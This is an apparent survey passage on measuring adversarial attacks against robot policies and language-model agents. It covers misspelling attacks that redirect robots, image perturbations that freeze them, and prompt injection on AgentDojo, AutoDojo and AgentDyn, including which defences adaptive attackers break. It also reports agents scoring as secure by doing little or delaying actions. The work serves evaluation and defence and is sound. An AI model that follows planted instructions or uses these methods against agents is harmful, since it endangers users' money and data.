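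The published results also lack a failure rate without an attack. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report that OpenVLA fails 23.5% of ordinary LIBERO trials on average, and 46.3% in the Long suite. Five trials of each of ten tasks would make 50 trials per suite, but most of the percentages that Yan and colleagues report match whole numbers of failures out of 42, 30, 42 and 24 trials in the four suites. They may have excluded trials that failed without an attack, which would be reasonable, but they don't say so.

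Some of the altered instructions left out information needed for the task. In one example, "the black bowl" became "the one", and the robot picked up the wrong object. A person might have done the same, so this failure is weak evidence about the model's robustness.

In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker less access. The attacker, a small language model, edits the instruction and learns from the resulting rollouts without seeing the victim's weights. They trained it against π0.5 on seven tasks from each suite, then tested it on the other three against six victims. It could change up to 200 characters, but changed only 13 on average when its goal was task failure.

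Average success fell from 93.9% to 73.3%. More than half of that loss came from the Goal suite, where success fell from 100% to 51.1%, compared with a drop of 8.9 percentage points in each of the Spatial and Object suites. This makes sense, because the scene in the Goal suite doesn't reveal which task the robot should do. Each victim faced only 15 trials per suite, so a single trial shifts its success rate by 6.7 points and results for individual victims are very uncertain. But across all six victims, 44 of the 90 Goal trials failed, which is too large a drop for that uncertainty to matter.

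Training the attacker seems to have contributed little. An untrained GPT-5 mini with the same editing tools lowered success by 14.5 points, compared with 16.7 for the trained attacker, although the untrained model changed more than twice as many characters. Wu and colleagues did not test random edits of the same length.

### Slowing the robot

They also trained one attacker to make the rollouts longer and another to cause more constraint violations, such as collisions and excessive force. The average rollout grew from 184 steps to 282. But a robot that fails usually keeps trying until the time limit, so some of the increase may reflect more failures. Comparing only the trials that succeed both with and without the attack would show whether the attack made the robot slower at the task.

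This attacker changed 122 characters on average, more than twice the length of the orange juice instruction in the table. Its tools could add requests to check the result or divide the task into steps, so a robot that takes longer after such a request may be following its instruction.

Constraint violations rose by a third, from 618 per rollout to 823. The 618 in normal operation is more than three violations per step, so most of them can't be serious accidents. The count hardly changed in the Spatial and Object suites. Dividing the count by the number of steps and reporting hard collisions separately would make the result easier to interpret.

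### Freezing the robot

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, tried to stop the robot altogether. Their attacker knows the model's weights but not the user's instruction, and may change each pixel value by up to 4 levels out of 255. The attacker tries to make the model output a token that ends its sequence of actions or means "do nothing".

The attack optimises one image against 20 possible instructions at once. Between image updates, it replaces words in those instructions with synonyms that make freezing less likely, so that the image has to work against difficult wordings too.

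| Attack on the image | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 8.3% | 0% |
| PGD with one instruction | 20.1% | 17.0% | 2.5% |
| PGD with 20 varied instructions | 70.1% | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| Full attack | 73.3% | 95.4% | 59.8% |

Random noise almost never froze the models, so the optimisation clearly matters here. Most of the gain came from using many instructions. Searching for difficult wordings added a few points, but about 11 for π0.

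These rates are shares of images, so this is an open-loop test. It may still predict closed-loop results fairly well when the attack's goal is to freeze the robot. An attack that moves the arm also changes the camera's view, so the perturbation may not work on the next image. If the arm stays still and nothing else moves, the next image is the same, and the same perturbation should freeze the robot again. This requires that the attacker keep the perturbation in place and that the robot's software not respond to an empty action by retrying or switching to a backup. A closed-loop test would measure how long the arm stays still.

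### Making the robot do a different task

Puthumanaillam and colleagues set a more demanding goal. The attacker makes a small change to the instruction before the rollout, and succeeds only if the robot completes a different task that the attacker chose. In their main example, the user wants the bowl on the stove and the attacker wants it on the plate. The attacker may write "staove" for "stove", but may not mention the plate or tell the robot to ignore its instruction.

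Before looking for such a misspelling, the experimenters tell the robot directly to put the bowl on the plate. If it can't, a misspelling is unlikely to make it do so, and counting the trial as a failed attack would make an incompetent robot look secure. They also check that the robot puts the bowl on the stove when the original instruction is intact. Otherwise, its failure to do so after a misspelling would not be evidence that the attack worked. The success rate covers only the *attackable* cases, which pass both checks in the same scene.

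The search for a misspelling resembles imitation learning, with the model itself as the expert:

1. Run the model with the original instruction and with the attacker's instruction, and record the images it sees.
2. For each candidate misspelling, compare the model's moves on those images with its moves under each of the two instructions.
3. Run the candidates whose moves are most like those for the attacker's task, and keep any that achieve it.
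4. Add the images from these runs to the collection and repeat.

The fourth step deals with the problem that Ross and colleagues identified in imitation learning. A misspelling may produce the right moves on recorded images but the wrong ones in the positions to which its own earlier moves have led. The study's error bound expresses this with d(k), the gap at the k-th camera reading between the attacked run and a run that achieves the attacker's task. The gap starts at zero and grows by at most

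$$d(k+1) \le \alpha\,d(k) + L\,m(k)$$

Here m(k) is the difference between how the two runs would act in the state that the attacked run has reached. L limits how far a difference in action can move the state, and α limits how much an existing gap can grow between readings. The formula resembles the stability inequality for imitation learning, but here the attacker needs the errors to be small. If α is above 1, early differences matter most, because they can grow at every later reading.

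| Victim | Moves per camera reading | Original task, no attack | Attacker's task, told directly | Redirected, attackable cases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-0 | 1 | 94.7% | 91.9% | 82.8% |
| OpenVLA | 1 | 76.5% | 69.4% | 91.8% |
| Octo | 4 | 75.1% | 70.8% | 88.6% |
| π0.5 | 5 | 94.2% | 91.7% | 97.5% |
| MolmoAct | 8 | 86.6% | 82.1% | 93.4% |
| GR00T-N1 | 8 | 93.9% | 92.6% | 96.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 8 | 97.1% | 94.8% | 93.9% |
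| SmolVLA | 10 | 88.8% | 85.4% | 94.7% |
| π0-FAST | 10 | 85.5% | 82.9% | 95.6% |

Successful misspellings typically changed only two to five characters. The last column covers only attackable cases, so the risk over all trials is lower. For OpenVLA, 46% to 69% of cases could be attackable, depending on how much its failures at the two tasks overlap, so the attack would redirect it in roughly 42% to 64% of all cases.

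The three models that execute the fewest moves per reading have the three lowest redirection rates. This fits the idea that frequent feedback helps, but the models differ in many other ways. Running one model with several chunk lengths would test the idea properly.

In π0.5, the effect depends on the misspelled word. When the experimenters replaced the model's internal values for that word with those for the correct spelling, its first moves no longer resembled the attacker's task. Doing the same for "put" or "bowl" had little effect. A spelling corrector also lowered π0.5's redirection rate in the Goal suite from 95.1% to 31.8%.

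The attacker has a considerable advantage in this test, because the search can try misspellings in the exact scene and starting state used for scoring. The results don't show whether a misspelling would still work if the bowl stood a few centimetres to the left.

The redirection study's results for OpenVLA-OFT also conflict with those in *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *LIBERO-Plus* changed the object named in the instruction, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce in the same scene, and success fell almost to zero, especially for OpenVLA-OFT. The robot usually went for the original object. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success in the Object suite hardly changed. Yet the redirection study reports that OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.2% of the attackers' tasks in that suite when told directly, and that misspellings redirected it in 95.0% of attackable cases. It is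 hard to see how a model that does the original task with no instruction would do another because of a few wrong letters. The two studies may have used different versions of the model or different kinds of target, but until someone resolves the conflict, the redirection result for OpenVLA-OFT is doubtful.

### Ordinary changes that cause failure

LIBERO-Plus consists of the LIBERO tasks with changes that no attacker has optimised. According to *DIVA*, a 2026 paper on robot policies, the benchmark has 10,030 variants covering seven kinds of change, and a model attempts each variant once. The success rates in the table come from Fei and colleagues.

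| Victim | Standard LIBERO | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Objects added or moved | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% | 81.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% | 61.0% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 70.3% | 63.3% |

OpenVLA fails 73.2% of the time when its instruction is reworded with no intent to harm. The gradient-based change of words made it fail only slightly more often, 79.2% of the time. Harmless rewording lowers π0's success by 33 points, while SABER's edits lowered it by 27. These comparisons are rough because the tasks and model versions differ, but they show that a failed task is little evidence that an attack was well designed.

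Some of the changes in LIBERO-Plus are large. The camera may move up to twice as far away or swing 15° to 75° around the scene, and the arm's joints may start 0.1 to 0.5 from their usual positions, or about 6° to 29° if the unit is radians. The rewritten instructions can be much longer than the originals, whereas SABER's edits for task failure were short. A model that fails after a large camera move might still withstand a change of a few levels in pixel values.

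Newer models do better overall, but each has its own weak points. One model in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeds in 80.0% of LIBERO-Plus trials, but in only 60.8% of those with a different starting pose. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds in 96.2% of trials with a different starting pose, but in 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with rearranged objects. Rewording the instruction has no effect on the policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), but moving the camera cuts its success to 9.8%. An attack that changes the apparent viewpoint would look much stronger against this last model than against the others.

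### A fair comparison with harmless changes

The experimenter can test whether an attack does more than disturb a fragile model by running the same victim from the same starting states with the attack and with a change of equal size that isn't designed to cause failure. For an attack on pixels, this control is random noise with the same size limit; for a patch, it is an unoptimised pattern of the same size in the same place; and for an instruction, it is a random edit of the same kind that changes the same number of characters. Only trials that succeed without any change should count, and the attack's added effect is the difference between the two failure rates.

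Turning the camera by even 2° can alter many pixels by far more than 4 levels, so moving the camera is not an equal change to compare with an attack on pixels. It is the right comparison for an attacker who can bump the camera or push the table. Covering a camera is another useful control. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. An attack on the main camera that leaves success at that level is no more effective than covering the camera.

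The harmless changes should also get the same number of tries as the attack. Suppose a random misspelling has a 2% chance of making the robot put the bowl on the plate. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 misspellings works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, close to the rates in the redirection study. The robot would still be vulnerable to anyone who could make 100 attempts in a copy of the scene, but the search's comparison of moves would have contributed little. General fragility is a less likely explanation for redirection than for failure, because a robot disrupted by a misspelling has many ways to fail and only a few ways to put the bowl on the plate. The experimenters would still need to count how often random misspellings produce that result.

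## Testing on language-model agents and conversations

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A finished reply stays in the conversation and becomes part of the input for every later reply. A *language-model agent* also calls *tools*, which are functions that read or change something outside the model, such as a mailbox or a bank account. If the agent deletes an email, a later search won't find it. A mistake can therefore affect the model's later output through the reply it is writing, the conversation, or whatever its tools have changed.

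### Three levels of test

| Level | What the tester fixes in advance | What the victim's output can change |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared transcript with one scored reply | Everything before the reply | Later tokens of the same reply |
| Scripted conversation | All the user's messages | The victim's own side of the conversation |
| Live environment with tools | The request and the starting state | Anything the agent reads after its first action |

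Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay a bill. With a prepared transcript, the tester supplies the request and the text of the bill, then scores the assistant's next message. In a live environment, the assistant has to find the file containing the bill, read it and make the payment. If it opens the wrong file, it may never read the bill or anything an attacker has hidden in it.

The earlier replies in a prepared transcript often come from another model or a person, so the victim continues from outputs it might not have produced, as in teacher forcing. If their author was more accurate than the victim, the test leaves out the victim's own mistakes and their consequences, and if less accurate, the victim has to deal with mistakes it would not have made. This matters more when earlier mistakes strongly affect later replies, an effect researchers can measure without an attacker.

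### Keeping a running total

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability p^t. At 99% accuracy, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. The chance falls to one half at

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps, which is about 69 for an accuracy of 99% and 693 for 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point per step makes the task ten times as long.

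*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that is difficult almost entirely because of its length. The model receives a dictionary that gives each word a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user sends one word, and the model adds its number to a running total. The words don't depend on the model's answers, so the conversation is scripted. A turn counts as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

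The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have been at most about 95.5% per turn. Since it was almost perfect on the first turn, its accuracy must have dropped as the conversation went on.

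### Mistakes in the model's own context

The drop could come from the length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Even with no wrong answers in the history, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell further, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

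Larger models lost less accuracy as conversations grew longer, but they were no better at handling earlier mistakes. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got worse as it contained more errors. Testing them on a prepared transcript with only correct replies would therefore have overstated their reliability after a few mistakes of their own.

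Self-conditioning increases the number of mistakes that follow the first one, but it can't lower the chance of a run with no mistakes because it starts only after a mistake. If the error rate is 1% until the first mistake and 5% afterwards, the chance of 100 correct steps is still 36.6%, but the expected number of mistakes over 100 steps rises from 1 to about 2.5. Errors compound in a similar way in imitation learning. An attacker who forces one early mistake might therefore cause more without intervening again, although Sinha and colleagues did not test any attacks.

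Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to those answers. This task makes it fairly easy to ignore them, because all the words are still in the conversation and the model can add them up again. The result doesn't show that reasoning protects agents in a live environment, where an agent that has paid the wrong person can't repair the mistake by redoing the calculation.

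Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. This is weaker evidence, since an agent may repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it. The controlled experiment is also limited, because the wrong answers in the history were artificial. Giving a model two histories with equally many errors, one its own and one from another model, would show more directly how much it matters who wrote the transcript.

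### Instructions planted in data

The form of *prompt injection* that matters most for agents is planting instructions in data the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted task. Current results depend heavily on whether the attacker may revise the planted text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one defence that stopped every attack when the text was fixed, but only 72% when the attacker could learn from earlier attempts.

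These tests use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four workplaces with working tools and includes ordinary user tasks and planted tasks for each. In the banking workplace, for example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, while the planted task is to send money to the attacker. *AgentDojo* pairs each user task with every planted task from the same workplace, and puts the planted text in data that the agent has to read for the user's task.

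| Suite | User tasks | Planted tasks, 2024 | Pairs, 2024 | Pairs, version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack (team messages) | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| All | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

The last column comes from *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on a defence. Workspace has grown from 38% to 59% of the pairs, so overall success rates from 2024 and from version 1.2.1 are not comparable. In some recent tests, Workspace was the hardest suite to attack. When that is true, its larger share would lower the overall success rate even if the agent had not changed.

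After each rollout, a program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the planted one. It inspects the state of the environment, for example whether money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because the planted text might mislead it too.

AgentDojo reports three scores: the share of user tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack, and the attack success rate. The first two are needed because an agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero, the best possible score, but is useless. *SecOPD* points out that a single run can count toward both scores under attack, because an agent may do the planted task and then finish the user's.

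### Agreeing to an action and completing it

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) directly compare scoring one reply with scoring a whole rollout. While searching for effective planted texts, they had a language model judge from the agent's first reply whether the agent intended to do the planted task. They then compared these judgments with AgentDojo's checks on the finished rollout. The first two rows below follow from the judge's reported accuracy, precision and recall.

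| | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack successful, judging by the first reply | 98% | 20% |
| Agent completed the planted task | 51% | 6% |
| Share of judged successes that were real | 52.3% | 29.4% |
| Real successes that the judge missed | None | None |

Scoring the first reply would have roughly doubled the attack success rate for Qwen3-4B and more than tripled it for GPT-5. The driving tests showed the opposite pattern, as attacks with damaged prompts succeeded more often in the simulator than on recorded scenes. One likely reason is that a planted task can require several correct tool calls, any of which can go wrong, while a driving attack only has to make the car drift off its path. Some of the gap may also come from the judge misreading the first reply.

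The first reply was still useful for ruling attacks out. For GPT-5, the judge dismissed about 80% of the cases, and none of those attacks succeeded. For Qwen3-4B, it dismissed fewer than 2%, so it means little that none of those attacks succeeded either.

### When the attacker can revise the text

AgentDojo's usual attack is a fixed, hand-written template that can carry any planted task. In AutoDojo, a language model reads earlier attempts and how often each succeeded, then writes a new one. It has six rounds and no access to the victim's weights or information about which defence is running. The planted text doesn't change during a rollout, so this attacker uses feedback only before the scored run.

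The table gives attack success rates for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack | Revised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters out text that a classifier flags | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters out text that a classifier flags | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Removes planted instructions with a language model | 12.6% | 33.4% |
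| DRIFT | Restricts tool calls to a plan based on the request | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard ranks as the safest of the four under the fixed attack but third under the revised attack. The differences were smaller on models that already resist the attack. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the revised attack's success rate against PIGuard was 4.6%, up from zero with the fixed attack. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases without any defence, so a near-zero rate on that model is no evidence that an added defence works.

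The filters failed most often when the user let the data determine the agent's actions, for example by asking it to do everything on a to-do list. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the revised attack succeeded in 54.2% of such cases, compared with 17.3% when the request specified the action and its details. Filters flag text that resembles an instruction, but the legitimate items on a to-do list are instructions too. Three defences that limit what the agent may do (Progent, DRIFT and ROPE) kept the attack's success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request.

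Adaptive attacks can be weaker than fixed ones. Ma and colleagues ran four other adaptive attacks with the same number of trials, and the best of them succeeded in only 5.7% of cases against DataFilter, less than half the rate of the fixed template. Their own attack also scored below the template in a few places, because they required its text to differ from every text it started from. A real attacker can reuse an old text that works, so the relevant figure is the highest success rate among all the attacks.

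Access to the weights did not guarantee a stronger attack either. On Qwen3-4B, Hofer and colleagues reached about 24% with a gradient-guided search and 45% with a language model that rewrote the text using only the victim's responses. In a smaller comparison, replacing tokens at random worked at least as well as following the gradient. Gradients were also a poor guide for attacking the forecaster TimeMoE.

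Adaptive tests take a lot of compute, so researchers often run them on a small part of the benchmark. *SecPO* (2026) applies the fixed attack to all tasks and adaptive attacks to 80 chosen pairs, with a fresh environment for each candidate text. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses 40 cases from a subset selected for being vulnerable. It finds that defences with low attack success rates under fixed attacks reach up to 50.0% under adaptive ones. Because of how the cases were selected, 50.0% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.

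Earlier papers also criticised fixed tests. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) criticised several defence papers for leaving out adaptive attacks, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) noted that common defences had been designed around fixed, hand-written examples. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), that study broke twelve defences with success rates above 90%, and an earlier one by Zhan and colleagues broke eight with rates above 50%. The attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* had far more computing power and knowledge of the defence than AutoDojo's, which helps explain their much higher success rates.

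Persistence also helps attackers in conversations without tools. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacking agent tried for hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from each victim model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all of them within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so later, so a ten-round test might have ranked it as secure. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user received it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This result may not extend to agents with tools, because recognising a known secret in a reply is easier than recognising a harmful payment.

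### Agents that look secure because they do little

An agent may also pass a security test because it is too weak to complete the planted task. Suppose one agent follows planted instructions 80% of the time but completes only 25% of the tasks it attempts, while another follows them 30% of the time and completes 90%. The attack succeeds in 20% of cases against the first agent and 27% against the second. The first agent's rate is lower only because it is less capable, and if an upgrade raised its completion rate to 90%, the attack would succeed in 72% of cases.

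Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, Gemma3-4B resisted gradient-guided attacks better than Qwen3-4B but completed fewer ordinary tasks. A model may therefore seem resistant only because it can't do the task the attacker plants. Testers can check for this by giving the agent that task openly, as a user's request, which AgentDojo supports. The redirection study on robots used the same check before counting a trial. The attack success rate over all cases describes the present danger, and the rate over tasks the agent can complete describes how well it resists.

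A capable agent can also score well by putting off actions. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but the agent had often delayed financial actions whose details were unclear. To reduce this inaction, the experimenters then instructed it to act without asking for clarification. Whether that makes the test more realistic depends on how people will use the agent. If a user is there to answer, asking before a payment may protect them, but only if they notice that something is wrong. AgentDojo can't measure this protection because it has no user who replies.

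### A harder successor

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) criticises AgentDojo mainly because its tasks are too predictable. Only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. A defence can therefore fix the plan at the start, ignore every instruction in the data, and lose little usefulness. Real data also contain instructions that an agent needs to follow, such as a notice on a checkout page that it must log in first.

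AgentDyn has 60 user tasks and 560 pairs. Every task requires new planning and contains at least one helpful instruction. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues used AgentDojo's fixed template as the attack. The agents in this table run on GPT-4o, except Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore planted instructions.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
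|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any data. This works well on AgentDojo, but here it completes no tasks, so its perfect security score is no better than that of an agent that does nothing. PromptGuard2 appears not to reduce usefulness when there is no attack. During an attack, it discards the whole tool result, including the information the agent needs, and usefulness falls by almost two thirds.

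Meta SecAlign offers the best balance in the table, but attacks against it succeed more than four times as often as on AgentDojo, where the rate was 1.9%. Because the template is the same, the increase must come from the new tasks, the planted goals or the places where the text appears. Li and colleagues concentrated on somewhat older models because they suspect that newer ones were trained on this widely used template. If so, attacks on a new model may fail only because it recognises the template. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models, so AgentDyn is better evidence about lost usefulness than about security. AutoDojo can run its revised attacks on AgentDyn's tasks too.

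### Where the planted text enters

AgentDojo sometimes gives the attacker implausible access. In one task, the planted text is in the main text of an innocent person's website, though the owner would have no reason to put it there. On that kind of page, AgentDyn lets the attacker control only an advertising banner.

The position of the attack text can even change which model looks safer. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo's four suites, putting identical text either in a tool's result or in the tool's description, which the model reads before choosing a tool. Moving the text from the result to the description raised the attack success rate for Gemini 3 Flash from 8.8% to 74.6% and lowered it for GPT-4.1 from 54.9% to 6.8%.

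Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order between the ranking based on tool results and the ranking based on descriptions. About half would change order if the rankings were unrelated, so the first ranking was almost no guide to the second. For most models, however, testing only tool results did not miss a large weakness. It understated the worse of a model's two rates by a median of 1.4 percentage points. The mean was higher, at 9.1 points, because two models accounted for most of the total.

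Attacks through tool descriptions are possible only if an attacker can write the descriptions, for example by publishing a tool that others install. For an agent whose tools all come from its own developer, only the test results for attacks through tool output are relevant. A defence needs testing against both kinds of attack if outsiders supply tools. Sakib and colleagues found that repeating the user's request, or marking tool output as untrusted, greatly reduced attacks through tool output but left agents much more exposed to attacks through descriptions. A filter that also took the descriptions into account reduced both.

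## Scoring an attack and checking the experiment

Several of the doubtful results so far came from the scoring rather than the attack. Some tests had no clean baseline or random control, and others used only ten runs. The procedure below catches most of these errors and applies to both pole balancers and language-model agents.

### Before the first attacked run

The experimenter should first write down the success condition, including the quantity measured, the threshold, how long the quantity must exceed it, and how many attempts the attacker gets. If the experimenter chooses the condition after seeing the results, an attack can appear to succeed by chance. For example, if an attack has no effect and each of 20 independent conditions has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. For the same reason, the experimenter should choose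 the attack's settings on one set of starting states and score it on another.

The next item is the clean baseline, in the task's original units. A score of 120 is hard to interpret without the scores of a random agent and a competent one. A few clean rollouts longer than the planned test are also useful, since some CartPole networks with perfect scores became unstable when run for longer, even without an attack.

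### Random perturbations of equal budget

With a per-value limit of ε, FGSM moves every input value by the full ε, so a fair control also moves every value by ε, up or down at random. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε moves each value by only ε/2 on average, so using it as the control exaggerates the attack's advantage.

Random search can also test the attack itself. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey of attacks and defences, standard attacks need improvement if a random search within the same budget finds errors they missed.

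Random perturbations can't replace an optimised attack. *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms* (Liu, Lee and Sarkar, 2024) compared agents from five training algorithms on five simulated robots. Agents trained with the SAC algorithm were among the most robust to simple added perturbations, but a gradient-based attack on their actions did severe damage even at a small budget. The two kinds of attack had budgets on different scales, so the results don't show how much of the extra damage came from optimisation.

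### Pairing rollouts by seed

A *seed* is the number that starts a simulator's random number generator. Two rollouts with the same seed have the same starting state and, in a well-built simulator, the same random events. The experimenter can therefore run each seed with and without the attack and subtract. In this invented example, some seeds are much harder than others:

| Seed | Clean return | Return under attack | Difference |
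|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 230 | −20 |
| 2 | 180 | 165 | −15 |
| 3 | 90 | 70 | −20 |
| 4 | 220 | 195 | −25 |

The average loss is 20 points. If the experimenter ignores the pairing, the standard error of that average is about 49 points, so the loss could easily be due to chance. With pairing, the standard error is about 2 points.

The attacker needs its own random number generator. If it draws from the simulator's, the attacked rollout will contain different random events from the clean rollout it is compared with. Running each seed twice without the attack shows how much the rollouts still vary. The excess-deviation scores for driving lacked this control.

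### Sweeping the budget

A single attack budget may be too small to matter or so large that any victim would fail, so the experimenter should test several, starting from zero. Carlini and colleagues recommend increasing the budget until the attack always succeeds. If the victim still performs well when the attacker is allowed to replace its entire input, the test probably contains a mistake.

The best possible attack can't get weaker as the budget grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can still use a small perturbation. Real attacks sometimes do get weaker. FGSM, for example, always uses its full budget and can overshoot, and in Liu and colleagues' tests the damage from gradient-based attacks fluctuated as the budget rose. The experimenter can correct for this by reporting, at each budget, the lowest average return under any attack of that size or smaller.

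The attack budgets tested should also be closely spaced in the range where the damage occurs. On HalfCheetah, Liu and colleagues found that the largest drop in performance from simple perturbations of the observations came between 0 and 10% of their scale. A sweep that started at 25% would have missed it.

The *area under the return-budget curve* reduces a sweep to one number. If R(ε) is the average return at budget ε, the normalised area is

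$$A = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}\,R(0)}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} R(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

The score is the area under the victim's curve of return against attack budget, divided by the area for an unharmed victim, so a victim that loses nothing scores 1. Suppose the returns are 200, 190, 180, 120 and 40 at budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. Joining the points with straight lines gives areas of 0.975, 0.925, 2.25 and 2.0, which add up to 6.15. An unharmed victim would have an area of 200 × 0.05 = 10, so the score is 0.615. If the sweep stopped at 0.025, the same victim would score 4.15/5 = 0.83, so two scores are comparable only if they cover the same range of budgets. The score also doesn't show the shape of the curve, so a victim that loses a little at every budget can score the same as one that loses nothing at first and then collapses.

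### Reporting the worst rollouts

An average return can hide rare, very bad rollouts. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the mean of the worst cases, for example the worst 20% of rollouts. Suppose ten rollouts return 260, 250, 240, 230, 220, 210, 200, 150, −20 and −100. Their mean is 164. The worst 20% are the last two, so the CVaR at 20% is −60. A victim that returned 164 every time would have the same mean but a CVaR of 164.

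CVaR at 5% averages only the worst 5% of returns, so it needs many rollouts. With 120 rollouts, it averages six returns, and one unusual crash can change it considerably. Plotting every return avoids having to choose a percentage.

### A benchmark with 115,200 rollouts

Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) followed part of this procedure in *RoAd-RL*. They trained six agents, using DQN, PPO and SAC on each of two tasks, landing a simulated spacecraft (LunarLander) and driving in highway traffic. They tested each agent under no attack and under FGSM, PGD and JSMA, which changes only the few input values that most affect the output. They combined each of these four conditions with seven defences and with no defence, giving 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 configurations. For each configuration, they ran 40 rollouts per seed with three seeds at each of five budgets from 0 to 0.05, or 115,200 rollouts in all.

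The score is the normalised area under the return-budget curve. This table gives some of the results:

| Agent | Attack | No defence | Moving average | Outlier clipping | Adversarial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| LunarLander, DQN | PGD | 0.848 | 0.871 | −0.467 | −2.019 |
| LunarLander, PPO | PGD | 1.428 | 1.316 | −16.4 | −11.7 |
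| LunarLander, SAC | PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Highway, PPO | PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway, SAC | PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

Each rollout's seed depends only on the experiment's seed and the rollout's number, so a given rollout has the same seed under every attack and defence. This means the results would be easy to pair, but the published results contain no paired differences or confidence intervals. The software can calculate CVaR, but the paper doesn't report it.

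### An agent that improves under attack

The LunarLander agent trained with PPO scored 1.428 under PGD, apparently 43% better than without an attack. Mohan and colleagues warn against calling this robustness. The agent was weak to begin with, and they suggest that small perturbations acted as noise that sometimes helped it. At larger budgets its performance collapsed. The score is an area, so it combines the gain and the collapse in one number.

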